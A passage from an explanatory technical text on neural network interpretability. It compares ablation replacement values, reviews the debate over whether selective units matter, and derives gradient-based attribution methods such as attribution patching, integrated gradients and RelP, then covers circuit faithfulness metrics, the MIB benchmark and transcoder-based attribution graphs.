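Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's prediction, $M(x; u \leftarrow a)$ is its prediction when the constant $a$ replaces the unit's activation, and $L$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. The unit's importance is the average loss at $a^*$.

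No replacement value that is independent of the input can give a lower expected loss than $a^*$. Zero and the mean are constants, and $a^*$ is the constant with the lowest loss. Resampling writes a different value each time, so its expected loss is the average of the losses that those values would cause as constants, which cannot be lower than the loss at $a^*$. Li and Janson conclude that any damage above this minimum must come from spoofing, because the optimal constant contains no more information about the particular input than the other values do.

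If $L$ is the squared difference between outputs, the optimal constant in the example with activations of 2.6 and 2.4 is the mean, 2.5. The two methods give different results when later layers respond nonlinearly. For the unit that is always 0 or 4, the optimal constant is 0 or 4, and the measured importance is correctly zero.

Li and Janson tested optimal ablation on the attention heads and MLP layers of GPT-2 small, using the prompts about Mary and John. They compared the damage it caused with the damage from each of the other methods, and checked how well each method's ranking of the components agreed with the ranking from activation patching.

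| Replacement value | Optimal-ablation damage as a share of this method's damage (median component) | Rank correlation with activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampling | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

According to Li and Janson, nearly nine tenths of the damage that zero ablation attributed to the median component was spoofing. Zero ablation also ranked heads differently from patching, so researchers using the two methods to decide which heads to study would often choose different ones. The correlation of 0.907 shows that two quite different methods largely agree, although patching also misses some things and is not ground truth.

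The same choice affects the study of circuits, which are small sets of units and connections that researchers claim produce a given behaviour. To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and check how much of the behaviour survives. With 1,000 connections left intact on the name task, the best circuit under optimal ablation had 32% less loss than the best under patching, 62% less than under mean ablation and 88% less than under resampling.

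Optimal ablation also showed a smaller gap between circuits that people had worked out by hand and those found automatically. Under the other methods, automatically found circuits with fewer connections than the hand-made one had 84 to 85% less loss on the name task, which suggests that the human analysis had missed a great deal. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29% less loss. Li and Janson take this as further evidence that the other methods exaggerate the damage, because the people who worked out the hand-made circuits had studied the mechanism closely.

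That inference has a weakness because the constants are fitted to the task, and the circuit experiments fit many of them together. The constants are the same for every prompt, so they cannot supply the answer to any particular one. But they could push the model towards producing a name, or towards whatever else the prompts have in common, and that effect would be wrongly attributed to the circuit.

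Li and Janson also used an optimal constant to look for the layers that recall facts. GPT-2 XL completes "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" with "Paris". An earlier method, causal tracing, adds random noise to the tokens that name the subject, which makes the right answer less likely. It then restores the original activations in a few layers to see how much of the probability returns. Li and Janson replaced the subject's tokens with an optimal constant instead, which located the recall more precisely. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while no group of five layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise.

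Finding the constant requires a small training run for each unit. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts each constant at the unit's mean and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps of 20 examples each, stopping early if the validation loss fails to improve for 150 steps. *MIB* minimises the model's ordinary language-modelling loss, whereas Li and Janson measure the distance from the intact model's predictions. A constant that corrects the intact model's mistakes lowers the first loss but raises the second.

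### Are recognisable units more important?

The best-known argument over ablation evidence ran from 2018 to 2020 and concerned image classifiers. Researchers had found many neurons with an obvious preference, such as "cat neurons" that were active almost only for images of cats, and often used them to explain how a network worked. Morcos and Barrett point out in *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion* (2018) that nobody had established whether these neurons were more important than the many with no clear preference.

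Morcos and colleagues measured preference with a class selectivity index. For each unit, they found the class with the highest average activation, $\mu_{\max}$, and the average activation over all other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

A unit with an average activation of 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. Selectivity is 1 for a unit that is active for only one class and 0 for a unit that is equally active for all classes.

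They then set units to zero one at a time and recorded the change in test loss. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the increase in loss from removing it was 0.095, close to zero. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. They also found no evidence that selective units were more important in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. Repeating the analysis with mutual information, which captures a unit's information about several classes, gave similar results.

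A second set of experiments supported the same view. The researchers trained some networks on images with randomly shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise, and then removed units one after another without restoring any. These networks lost accuracy sooner than those trained on true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same CIFAR-10 data with true labels, the five that did best on new images also withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Networks that generalised better seemed to depend less on any single unit. Morcos and colleagues concluded that explaining networks through their most selective units "may be misleading".

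### Damage to one class at a time

Zhou and colleagues replied that overall performance was the wrong measure. They ablated each unit of AlexNet and ResNet18 separately and measured accuracy for every class. One unit in the scene-recognition AlexNet responded to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

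Both groups could be right, because a large loss in one class barely changes overall accuracy. In a network with 365 classes and equal numbers of test images per class, a fall of 23 points in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Zhou and colleagues agreed that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to how much its removal reduced overall accuracy. But removing more selective units tended to do more damage to the worst-affected class, and for more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered some class's accuracy by over 10 points.

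Picking the worst of 365 classes for each unit makes the damage look larger, because some class will come out worst by chance even if a unit has no special role. To help control for this, Zhou and colleagues rotated the layer's activations at random, as in the Network Dissection test, and ablated the resulting directions one at a time. This damaged the worst-hit class less than ablating real units did, so at least part of the specialisation belongs to the units themselves.

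They also tested whether a unit's properties could predict which class would suffer most from its removal. They fitted a simple classifier to the responses of units in three trained copies of the network, then applied it to units from two other copies. It named the right class about 39% of the time, which is far better than chance among 365 classes but still wrong in most cases.

Meyes and colleagues reported a similar mixture in their digit classifier, where some neurons mattered for most digits, some for only a few, and some for none. In *Understanding the Importance of Single Directions via Representative Substitution*, by contrast, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) found that the interpretable units were highly independent of the rest of their layer but not critical to the network's performance on new images.

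### Comparing units across layers

Amjad and colleagues suspected that the original correlations were misleading because they pooled units from different layers. They noted that units in later layers tend to be more selective, and that ablating them tends to do less harm, perhaps because those layers contain more duplication. Suppose two units in an early layer have selectivities of 0.1 and 0.2 and cause damage of 5 and 6 when removed, while two in a late layer have selectivities of 0.7 and 0.8 and cause damage of 1 and 2. Within each layer, removing the more selective unit does more damage, but across all four units selectivity and damage are negatively correlated, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox.

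To test the idea, they trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, with 50 copies of each network for the first two datasets and 35 for CIFAR-10. They ranked the neurons by several measures, including a form of class selectivity, and ablated them cumulatively from either end of the ranking. They preferred this to ablating single neurons because a large network often has spare neurons, so removing one may have no visible effect.

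Like Morcos and colleagues, Amjad and colleagues found no sign that the informative neurons were the important ones when they ranked all the neurons together. But when they worked one layer at a time, ablating the most selective or most informative neurons generally did more harm than ablating random ones. About 70 of the 250 neurons in the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network were active. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing all the others had a negligible effect. The fourth layer had far more duplication. About 100 of its neurons were enough for full accuracy, but the researchers had to remove about 250 to destroy the network's ability to classify.

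This accounts for some but not all of the disagreement. The pattern was clear only in networks with ReLU activations, and it weakened under batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations. Morcos and colleagues had used batch normalisation in their convolutional networks. Pooling units across layers also cannot explain a negative correlation within a single layer. When Morcos and colleagues checked each layer separately, they found that most of the negative correlation in the CIFAR-10 network came from within the early layers, with no relationship in the later ones.

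### Snow, trees and doors

Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, related individual units to objects instead of classes. They studied VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. A separate image-labelling program marked the objects, parts, materials and colours in each picture, and the researchers matched each of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer with the concept whose location it tracked best.

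The four units whose removal most impaired the network's ability to recognize ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. After the team removed all four, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the 20 most important units reduced this accuracy to 53.5%, but accuracy over all 365 classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. The team ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on separate validation images, so chance patterns in the validation images could not affect the ranking.

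In the reverse experiment, which kept the 20 most important units and removed the other 492, the network still recognised ski resorts 77.7% of the time on the same two-way test. The result was similar across the 365 classes. Removing each class's top 20 units reduced accuracy to an average of 53.0%, while removing the other 492 reduced it by only 3.6 points. However, the 20 units are enough only for the two-way test. With the other 492 removed, accuracy over all classes was 2.1%.

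The study also helps explain why class selectivity had predicted so little. The units that best matched a recognisable concept were those that mattered to many classes. A snow detector, for example, is useful for ski resorts, glaciers and mountain paths, so it can be important and easy to recognise while being only moderately selective for any one of them.

Bau and colleagues also tested a network that generates pictures of churches. They found the 20 units in one layer that best matched the location of trees and set them to zero. Over 10,000 generated images, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed intact, and the network filled in walls and windows where the trees had been. This is stronger evidence than a search for damaging units, because the researchers chose the units by what they responded to and correctly predicted what their removal would do. But nearly half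 the tree area remained, so other units also help to draw trees.

They also did the reverse, forcing 20 door units to high activations. A door appeared if the location was suitable, such as a wall or an existing window, and its size and style fitted the building. In the sky or on a tree, the same activations produced almost nothing. A unit's effect therefore depends on what the rest of the network is doing, which an average over locations would have hidden.

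### Changing selectivity during training

Leavitt and Morcos (2020) objected to the whole approach in *Selectivity considered harmful*. They argued that ablation can show only how removing a neuron affects a network that was trained with that neuron present. It cannot show whether the network needed to develop selective neurons in the first place. It also cannot show that a property is unimportant, since several neurons may share it and compensate when one is removed.

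Their alternative was to control selectivity while the network learned. They added a term to the training loss:

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification loss} - \alpha \times \text{mean selectivity}$$

When $\alpha$ is negative, selectivity raises the loss, so training reduces selectivity. A positive $\alpha$ has the opposite effect. Twenty copies of each network were trained at each setting of $\alpha$.

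In ResNet18, trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, setting $\alpha$ to −1 lowered mean selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised test accuracy from 51.57% to 53.60%. Accuracy was no worse than in the ordinary network even when selectivity was down to 0.12. In ResNet20, trained on CIFAR-10, the researchers could cut selectivity by a factor of about 2.5 without losing accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a loss of around 2 percentage points. Raising selectivity in ResNet18 lowered accuracy at every strength they tried, to about 25% at the highest setting.

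A network might satisfy the penalty by moving its selectivity from single units to combinations of units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the combination of units with the highest selectivity. This maximum also fell as the penalty grew, so the selectivity had not merely moved to combinations. In the last two convolutional layers, however, the maximum stayed much the same, so the networks may still have represented classes separately there, but across several units.

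These experiments show that a network can classify images well with little class selectivity in its individual units, but not that selective units do nothing useful in a network trained without the penalty. The penalty may lead the network to a different solution, just as the object detector DETR can adapt to the absence of its encoder if it trains without one. Zhou and colleagues and Bau and colleagues studied networks trained without the penalty, so their results stand. The penalty also applied only to class selectivity, so a network with little of it could still contain units that respond to snow or wheels.

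### What later work has added

The dispute was never settled, partly because the participants were measuring different things. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) proposed a sharper test. If individual units matter because of the features they respond to, then ablating a unit that responds to curves should reduce accuracy on images that contain curves, and the reduction should grow with the unit's selectivity. If the network relies more on combinations of units, then ablating the combination that represents curves should reduce accuracy more than ablating any single unit.

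Later results fit a mixture of the two. Zhou and colleagues had already used random rotations to show that single units matter more than arbitrary combinations of units. In 2025, Dey and colleagues found that carefully chosen combinations can matter more than single units, since removing AlexNet's top principal components usually reduced accuracy more than removing its top neurons. Neither group selected directions by the feature they represent, so neither ran quite the experiment that Leavitt and Morcos had in mind.

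Research on language models has also made the original question less pressing. Arora and colleagues chose a behaviour, subject-verb agreement, and searched for the neurons that affected it, rather than starting with neurons that had a recognisable preference. They therefore didn't have to assume that such neurons are the important ones.

The choice of replacement value is a newer concern. The four vision studies that compared a unit's responses with the damage from its removal, from Morcos and colleagues to Bau and colleagues, all set removed units to zero. That was probably reasonable for ReLU networks, in which zero is a common activation. It is riskier for transformers, because the outputs of attention heads have no such natural default, and Li and Janson found that zero ablation greatly overstated the damage there.

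## Estimating importance from gradients

Ablation needs a separate forward pass for every unit on every input. Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization* (1988), ran into this cost on a much smaller scale, when they looked for the least useful units of a trained network in order to delete them. They defined the relevance of unit $i$ as the amount by which the network's error $E$ on the training set would rise without it:

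$$\rho_i = E_{\text{without } i} - E_{\text{with } i}$$

With $n$ units and $p$ training patterns, the exact calculation takes about $n \times p$ runs, so Mozer and Smolensky looked for an estimate. They imagined a coefficient $\alpha_i$ that multiplies the unit's activation before it reaches the next layer. The unit works normally at $\alpha_i = 1$ and has no influence at $\alpha_i = 0$. Relevance is then the error at 0 minus the error at 1, and they replaced that difference with the slope at 1:

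$$\rho_i \approx -\left.\frac{\partial E}{\partial \alpha_i}\right|_{\alpha_i = 1}$$

One backward pass per pattern computes this slope for every unit without changing the coefficients. Because $\alpha_i$ multiplies the activation $a_i$, the chain rule makes the slope equal to $a_i \times \partial E / \partial a_i$. The estimate for each pattern is therefore gradient times activation, with a minus sign because $E$ measures error, which rises when a useful unit is removed.

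In one of Mozer and Smolensky's tests, only the first of a network's four inputs determined the right answer. Its exact relevance was 5.36 and its estimated relevance was 0.46, while the other three inputs scored close to zero on both measures. The estimate was highest for the right input but more than ten times too small, probably because a trained output unit operates on the flat part of its S-shaped activation function. In another test, two of seven input features were enough to tell two groups of toy trains apart. Mozer and Smolensky removed the least relevant input, retrained the network and repeated this until two inputs remained. All 100 runs ended with a sufficient pair, whereas random removal would succeed 9.5% of the time.

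The choice of error measure mattered even in these tiny networks. One network had a hidden unit for a general rule that covered fifteen cases and a second hidden unit for a single exception. With absolute error, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With squared error, the rule unit scored 0.029 and the exception unit 0.033, which is the wrong order. This happened because the slope of the squared error shrinks towards zero as the output approaches its target, and the network had learned the fifteen ordinary cases best. Mishra's scores on answer tokens had a similar problem, because the loss there was already almost zero.

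### The Taylor estimate

The same reasoning works for any output measure and any replacement value. Let $m(a)$ be the output measure when the unit's activation is $a$ and the input stays the same, and let $a_0$ be the activation that the unit actually has. A Taylor expansion around $a_0$ gives the measure at a replacement value $r$:

$$m(r) = m(a_0) + (r - a_0)\,m'(a_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(r - a_0)^2\,m''(a_0) + \dots$$

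Dropping everything after the linear term and rearranging gives

$$m(a_0) - m(r) \approx (a_0 - r)\left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\right|_{a_0}$$

The left side is the effect of ablating the unit on this input. With $r = 0$, the right side is gradient times activation, so that score is a first-order estimate of zero ablation. With $r$ set to the unit's average, it estimates mean ablation. With $r$ set to the unit's activation on a chosen second input $x'$, it estimates activation patching, and researchers call it attribution patching:

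$$\text{AtP}(u) = \big(a_u(x) - a_u(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial a_u}$$

If the unit produces a vector, as an attention head does, the program multiplies coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products. Some papers subtract in the other order, which reverses the sign of every score.

The dropped terms grow with the distance between $a_0$ and $r$. Suppose $m(a) = a^2$ and $a_0 = 3$, so the slope is 6. Replacing the activation with 2.5 lowers the measure by 2.75, compared with an estimate of 3. Replacing it with 0 lowers the measure by 9, compared with an estimate of 18. Other things being equal, attribution patching between two similar prompts should therefore be more accurate than gradient times activation.

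To carry out attribution patching on one pair of inputs, a researcher:

1. runs the network on $x'$ and stores every unit's activation;
2. runs it on $x$ and stores the activations again;
3. runs one backward pass from the output measure on $x$;
4. multiplies each unit's difference in activation by its gradient.

For 500 pairs, this takes 1,000 forward passes and 500 backward passes, regardless of how many units the network has. A backward pass takes roughly as much arithmetic as two forward passes, so the total is equivalent to about 2,000 forward passes. Patching every neuron of Mishra's distilled 1.5B model one at a time would take about 60,000 times as many forward passes.

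The method extends to the connections between units, which circuit studies call edges. In a transformer, the input to a later unit $v$ is a sum of earlier outputs. A researcher can therefore ask what would happen if $v$ alone received the output that unit $u$ has on the second input, while every other unit received the original one. The estimate multiplies the change in $u$'s output by the gradient with respect to $v$'s input:

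$$\text{EAP}(u \to v) = \big(a_u(x) - a_u(x')\big)\cdot\frac{\partial m(x)}{\partial\, \text{in}_v}$$

This is edge attribution patching, or EAP.

Researchers still use plain gradient times activation when a second input is hard to construct. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning*, Onami, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied it to seven open-weight language models, using the probability of the correct answer as the output measure. They averaged each neuron's score over training questions, set the top 0.5% of neurons to zero, and tested the models on separate questions. On grade-school mathematics, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B fell from 80.1% to 0.8%, while zeroing the same number of random neurons left it at 74.9%.

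The random control was less stable on Swiss law examinations, where silencing random neurons raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 14.2% to 43.6% and lowered that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 35.0% to 9.8%. Silencing the chosen neurons still left both models less accurate than silencing random ones, but the size of the effect is hard to judge.

### Averaging the gradient along a path

A gradient taken at one point misses any change in slope between that point and the replacement value. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, instead averages the slope over the whole distance. The original method scores a network's inputs. It starts from a baseline input $x'$, moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and computes

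$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial m\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In practice, the program divides the line into $n$ equal steps, runs a forward and a backward pass at each, averages the gradients, and multiplies the average by the distance.

In the earlier example, $y = \text{ReLU}(3h - 5)$, gradient times activation gave 6 at $h = 2$, although ablating $h$ lowers the output by only 1. Integrating the gradient from $h = 0$ to $h = 2$ gives exactly 1, because the slope is 0 for the first five sixths of the interval and 3 for the rest, which averages 0.5 over a distance of 2. Approximating the integral with ten steps gives 1.2, since two of the ten points fall on the steep part.

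Integrated gradients also has the useful property that its input scores sum to the difference between the output at $x$ and the output at the baseline. Some papers call this completeness, but that word has a different meaning for circuits, so "conservation" is clearer here.

Applying the method to internal units is less straightforward, because their activations change as the input changes. Arora and colleagues compare three versions. The most principled, in their view, is conductance, proposed by Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan in 2019. It follows the same line from $x'$ to $x$ and adds up, step by step, the unit's gradient multiplied by the amount its activation has just changed:

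$$\text{Cond}(u) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial m(x^{(i)})}{\partial a_u}\Big(a_u(x^{(i)}) - a_u(x^{(i-1)})\Big)$$

Here $x^{(i)}$ is the input after $i$ of the $n$ steps. For text, the program blends the embedding vectors of the two prompts, since there is nothing halfway between two words.

Hanna and colleagues (2024) arrived at a near-copy of conductance, apparently independently. Their version averages the gradients first and then multiplies by the unit's total change:

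$$\text{IG-inputs}(u) \approx \big(a_u(x) - a_u(x')\big)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\partial m(x^{(i)})}{\partial a_u}$$

Conductance and IG-inputs agree when the unit's activation changes at a steady rate along the path. Suppose instead that the gradient is 4 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, and the activation stays at 0 until halfway and then rises to 2. Conductance is 0 because the activation changes only where the gradient is 0. IG-inputs multiplies the average gradient of 2 by the total change in activation of 2, which gives 4. Replacing the unit's gradient in IG-inputs with the gradient at the input of a later unit gives edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG).

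A third version, IG-activations, leaves the input at $x$ and moves the activations from their values on $x'$ to their values on $x$. If one unit moves alone and the steps are fine enough, the result is exactly the effect of activation patching, because integrating a slope recovers the total change. But that would need several passes for each unit, so it would be no faster than activation patching. *MIB* gives the number of passes as the number of steps times the number of layers, which is possible only if all the units in a layer move together. Each unit's score is then its share of the effect of replacing the whole layer.

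### Changing the backward pass

Whether we change units together or separately matters most when the units multiply each other. If the output is $y = g \times u$, with $g = 2$ and $u = 3$, then $y = 6$. The gradient with respect to $g$ is 3, and multiplying it by $g$ gives a score of 6. The gradient with respect to $u$ is 2, and multiplying it by $u$ also gives 6. The two scores add up to 12, twice the output.

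Integrated gradients increases both numbers together from zero. At a fraction $t$ of the way, $g$ is $2t$ and $u$ is $3t$, so the gradient with respect to $g$ is $3t$. This gradient averages 1.5 over the path, so the score of $g$ is $2 \times 1.5 = 3$. The score of $u$ is also 3, and the two add up to the correct total of 6. Halving the original gradient scores, known as the half rule, gives the same result with a single backward pass.

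| Method | Score of $g$ | Score of $u$ | Passes for one pair of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing each in turn | 6 | 6 | One altered forward pass per unit |
| Gradient times the change in activation | 6 | 6 | Two forward, one backward |
| Integrated gradients, moving both together | 3 | 3 | One forward and one backward per step |
| Half rule | 3 | 3 | Two forward, one backward |

Removing either number lowers the output by 6, since the product becomes zero. The plain gradient is therefore the better guide to the effect of removing one of them. The half rule is better for dividing the output between them, and no pair of scores can do both here.

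Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP; Bach et al., 2015) prioritises dividing up the output score. It passes the score backwards, dividing each unit's share among the units that fed into it in proportion to their contributions. If a linear unit computes $2a_1 + a_2$ with $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 4$, LRP splits its output of 6 into 2 for the first input and 4 for the second. For linear layers, this basic rule is the same as gradient times activation. Variants suppress small, noisy contributions or favour positive ones.

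The nonlinear parts of a transformer need separate treatment. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) collects rules for them, most of which freeze part of the calculation. The forward pass runs as usual, but the backward pass treats the frozen part as a constant, so no gradient flows through it.

| Part of the network | What it computes | Treatment in the backward pass |
|---|---|---|
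| Normalisation | The stream divided by a measure of its size | Freeze the divisor |
| Attention | A weighted sum of vectors from other tokens | Freeze the weights |
| Activation function (SiLU or GELU) | $x$ times a factor that depends on $x$ | Freeze the factor |
| Multiplicative gate | The product of two signals | Halve the gradient |

Freezing helps with normalisation. Suppose a layer divides the vector (3, 4) by its length, 5, so the first output is 0.6. Gradient times activation gives 0.384 for the first input and −0.384 for the second. These scores always add up to zero, because scaling the whole vector leaves the output unchanged. Freezing the divisor gives 0.6 and 0, which add up to the output but leave out the inputs' effect on the divisor.

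Removing the first input lowers the output by 0.6, which the frozen version estimates exactly. But removing the second input raises the output from 0.6 to 1, because the vector gets shorter. The ordinary gradient estimates this increase closely, while the frozen version misses it.

The half rule is needed because the MLP layers of most current language models contain a multiplication. In Llama 3.1, each layer computes two sets of signals from the same input $x$, passes one set through SiLU, and multiplies the two sets together. With the SiLU factor frozen as $s$, the neurons' activations are

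$$h(x) = s \odot (W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Doubling $x$ makes $h$ four times as large. Euler's theorem on such functions then gives

$$\sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial x_i} = 2h$$

Each gated layer on a path doubles the score that passes through it, so three in a row multiply it by eight. Halving the gradient at each multiplication restores the total. Arora and colleagues prove that this half rule, combined with frozen terms, satisfies conservation without averaging over steps.

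Relevance patching, or RelP, puts these rules into attribution patching. It multiplies the same difference in activation by the altered gradient, which Rezaei Jafari and colleagues write as a coefficient $\rho$:

$$\text{RelP}(u) = \big(a_u(x) - a_u(x')\big)\,\rho_u(x)$$

RelP still needs two forward passes and one backward pass. It can approximate activation patching much better where ordinary gradients fail. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large on the name task, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues published in 2024, also adapts LRP to transformers by changing how the backward pass handles their components. Both methods require researchers to choose suitable rules for each architecture, whereas ordinary gradients work on any network without adjustment.

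### Faithfulness and completeness

A list of scores becomes a circuit when a researcher keeps the highest-scoring units and discards the rest. Two numbers describe how well the chosen units account for the behaviour. Let $m(M)$ be the output measure for the intact model, $m(\varnothing)$ the measure with every candidate unit ablated, $m(C)$ the measure with only the circuit left intact, and $m(\bar{C})$ the measure with only the circuit ablated. Then

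$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\bar{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the logit difference is 4 in the intact model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 3.3 with only the circuit left, and 0.85 with only the circuit removed. Faithfulness is then 2.8/3.5 = 0.8 and completeness is 0.35/3.5 = 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so lower completeness is better, despite the name. High completeness means that the rest of the network can still produce much of the behaviour without the circuit.

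The gradient scores are used only to choose the circuit. Both numbers come from real ablations on the original model, with its normal forward pass, so a poor estimate shows up as a circuit that is larger or less faithful than it should be.

### Two hundred neurons for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues used these measures to compare units and scoring methods on Llama 3.1 8B. Their benchmark has four kinds of incomplete sentence. The simplest is "The parents", followed by "are" or "is". In two others, a second noun comes between the subject and the verb ("The secretaries near the cars" and "The athlete that the managers like"). In the fourth, the subject is inside a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers"). The output measure is the logit difference between the correct and incorrect verb forms. They scored every unit on the pairs set aside for selection, kept the top $k$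 units, and replaced the rest with their averages.

The hundredfold difference in size between circuits of MLP activations and circuits of MLP outputs, described earlier, was found using IG-activations as the scoring method. The distribution of scores helps explain the difference. Scores for MLP activations were more spread out, with more extreme values, so a few top neurons accounted for more of the total effect. Circuits of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits of SAE features.

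Switching to RelP closed the remaining gap. It produced the circuit of about 200 neurons mentioned earlier, which had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness in a model with roughly 459,000 MLP neurons per token. RelP needed one backward pass, while integrated gradients needed ten. It also gave better circuits for MLP outputs and the residual stream, and slightly better ones for SAE features of MLP outputs, but it did not help with SAE features of the residual stream.

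Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had found that in a smaller model, Pythia-70M, about 100 SAE features accounted for most of the same behaviour, while explaining half of it took around 1,500 neurons. The contrast with Llama shows how much conclusions about neurons depend on the model and on which values researchers call neurons.

The advantage of MLP activations did not depend on matched pairs. Arora and colleagues repeated the scoring with a baseline of zero instead of a second sentence, a setup closer to ordinary text, which has no matched counterpart. MLP activations still gave the smallest circuits, and RelP still beat integrated gradients, under both mean ablation and zero ablation. The advantage of activations over outputs also held in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters.

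However, the tests considered only MLP neurons for removal and left all the attention heads working. The figure of 200 therefore measures how few neurons the model needs for this choice of verb when all its attention heads are available, and the full mechanism is larger.

The researchers then scored the connections among the top 1,000 neurons. The score of a connection from neuron $s$ to neuron $t$ is the activation of $s$ multiplied by the gradient of $t$ with respect to $s$, again computed with the altered backward pass. To express this score as a share of the final output, they divided it by the activation of $t$ and multiplied by the importance score of $t$. Stopping the gradient at all MLP layers between the two neurons restricts the score to the direct effect of $s$ on $t$. This version worked best and reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 connections, which is far fewer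 than the number of candidates but still too many to study one by one.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Results like these are hard to compare across papers because each uses its own models, inputs and circuit sizes. *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, fixes these choices. Its part on circuits covers four language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: completing the sentences about two names, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about object colours, and school science questions. The benchmark pairs each input with a fixed counterfactual input and ablates the units outside a circuit by replacing their activations with those from the counterfactual.

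*MIB* measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's connections, so that a method is not judged by one convenient size. The area under the curve through these results is the circuit performance ratio (CPR), where higher is better. The area between the curve and a faithfulness of 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD), where zero is best. Finding units that help with the task improves a method's CPR. Its CMD also improves when it includes units that work against the right answer, so CMD is the better guide for reproducing what the model does.

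EAP-IG with five steps did best on average. On the name task in Qwen-2.5 0.5B, it had a CMD of 0.02 (lower is better), compared with 0.15 for plain EAP and 0.72 for random circuits. Exact activation patching of each connection had a CMD of 0.49 in this model, although it had the best result in GPT-2 small, at 0.02. *MIB* suggests that the exact method did poorly in Qwen because it is so slow that it was run on too few examples. Even a perfect measurement of each connection might not predict the effect of ablating thousands at once.

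*MIB* also includes a model trained to solve the name task with a known circuit, so the methods' rankings can be checked against the right answer. The score is the chance that a connection in the circuit ranks above one outside it, and guessing scores about 0.5. EAP-IG with interpolated activations reached 0.81, and plain EAP reached between 0.73 and 0.78, depending on the replacement value. Both methods clearly found real structure but still ranked many connections wrongly.

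Arora and colleagues ran RelP on the benchmark's Llama 3.1 tasks, where the units are whole attention heads and MLP layers. RelP's average CMD was 0.08, the same as plain EAP's, while EAP-IG had 0.10. These figures don't fully support their claim that RelP is the best method on these tasks. RelP's clear advantage for single neurons did not carry over to these larger units.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that CPR has its own weaknesses. The ten sizes are unevenly spaced, so the largest circuits dominate the area. A random ordering scores about 0.25 just because faithfulness must rise from near 0 to 1 between half the model and the whole model. Faithfulness also has no upper limit. The paper's own method, which trains a mask over the units, leads the benchmark's public ranking with an average CPR of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. A score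 that high means the circuits favour the right answer several times more strongly than the intact model does, so it is good evidence that the method finds helpful units, but not that its circuits behave like the model.

Combining methods can help too. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that some successful entries in a competition based on *MIB* merged several sets of scores, and some filtered out components with unstable effects.

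### Attribution graphs

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea of freezing to build a graph of the steps by which a model reaches one particular output. It makes the calculation between the graph's units linear, so the strengths of their connections are exact instead of estimated.

Their units are the features of a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that imitates the model's MLP layers. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. As with an SAE, training keeps most features inactive on any given input. The Anthropic team trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the largest transcoder for the small model replaced that model's MLP layers, the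 top prediction matched the original model's on only about half of the test prompts.

The researchers therefore build a corrected version for each prompt, which they call a local replacement model:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention weights and the divisors of its normalisation layers.
2. They hold these recorded values fixed.
3. They replace the MLP layers with transcoder features, and add a constant error term wherever the features fail to reproduce the original output.

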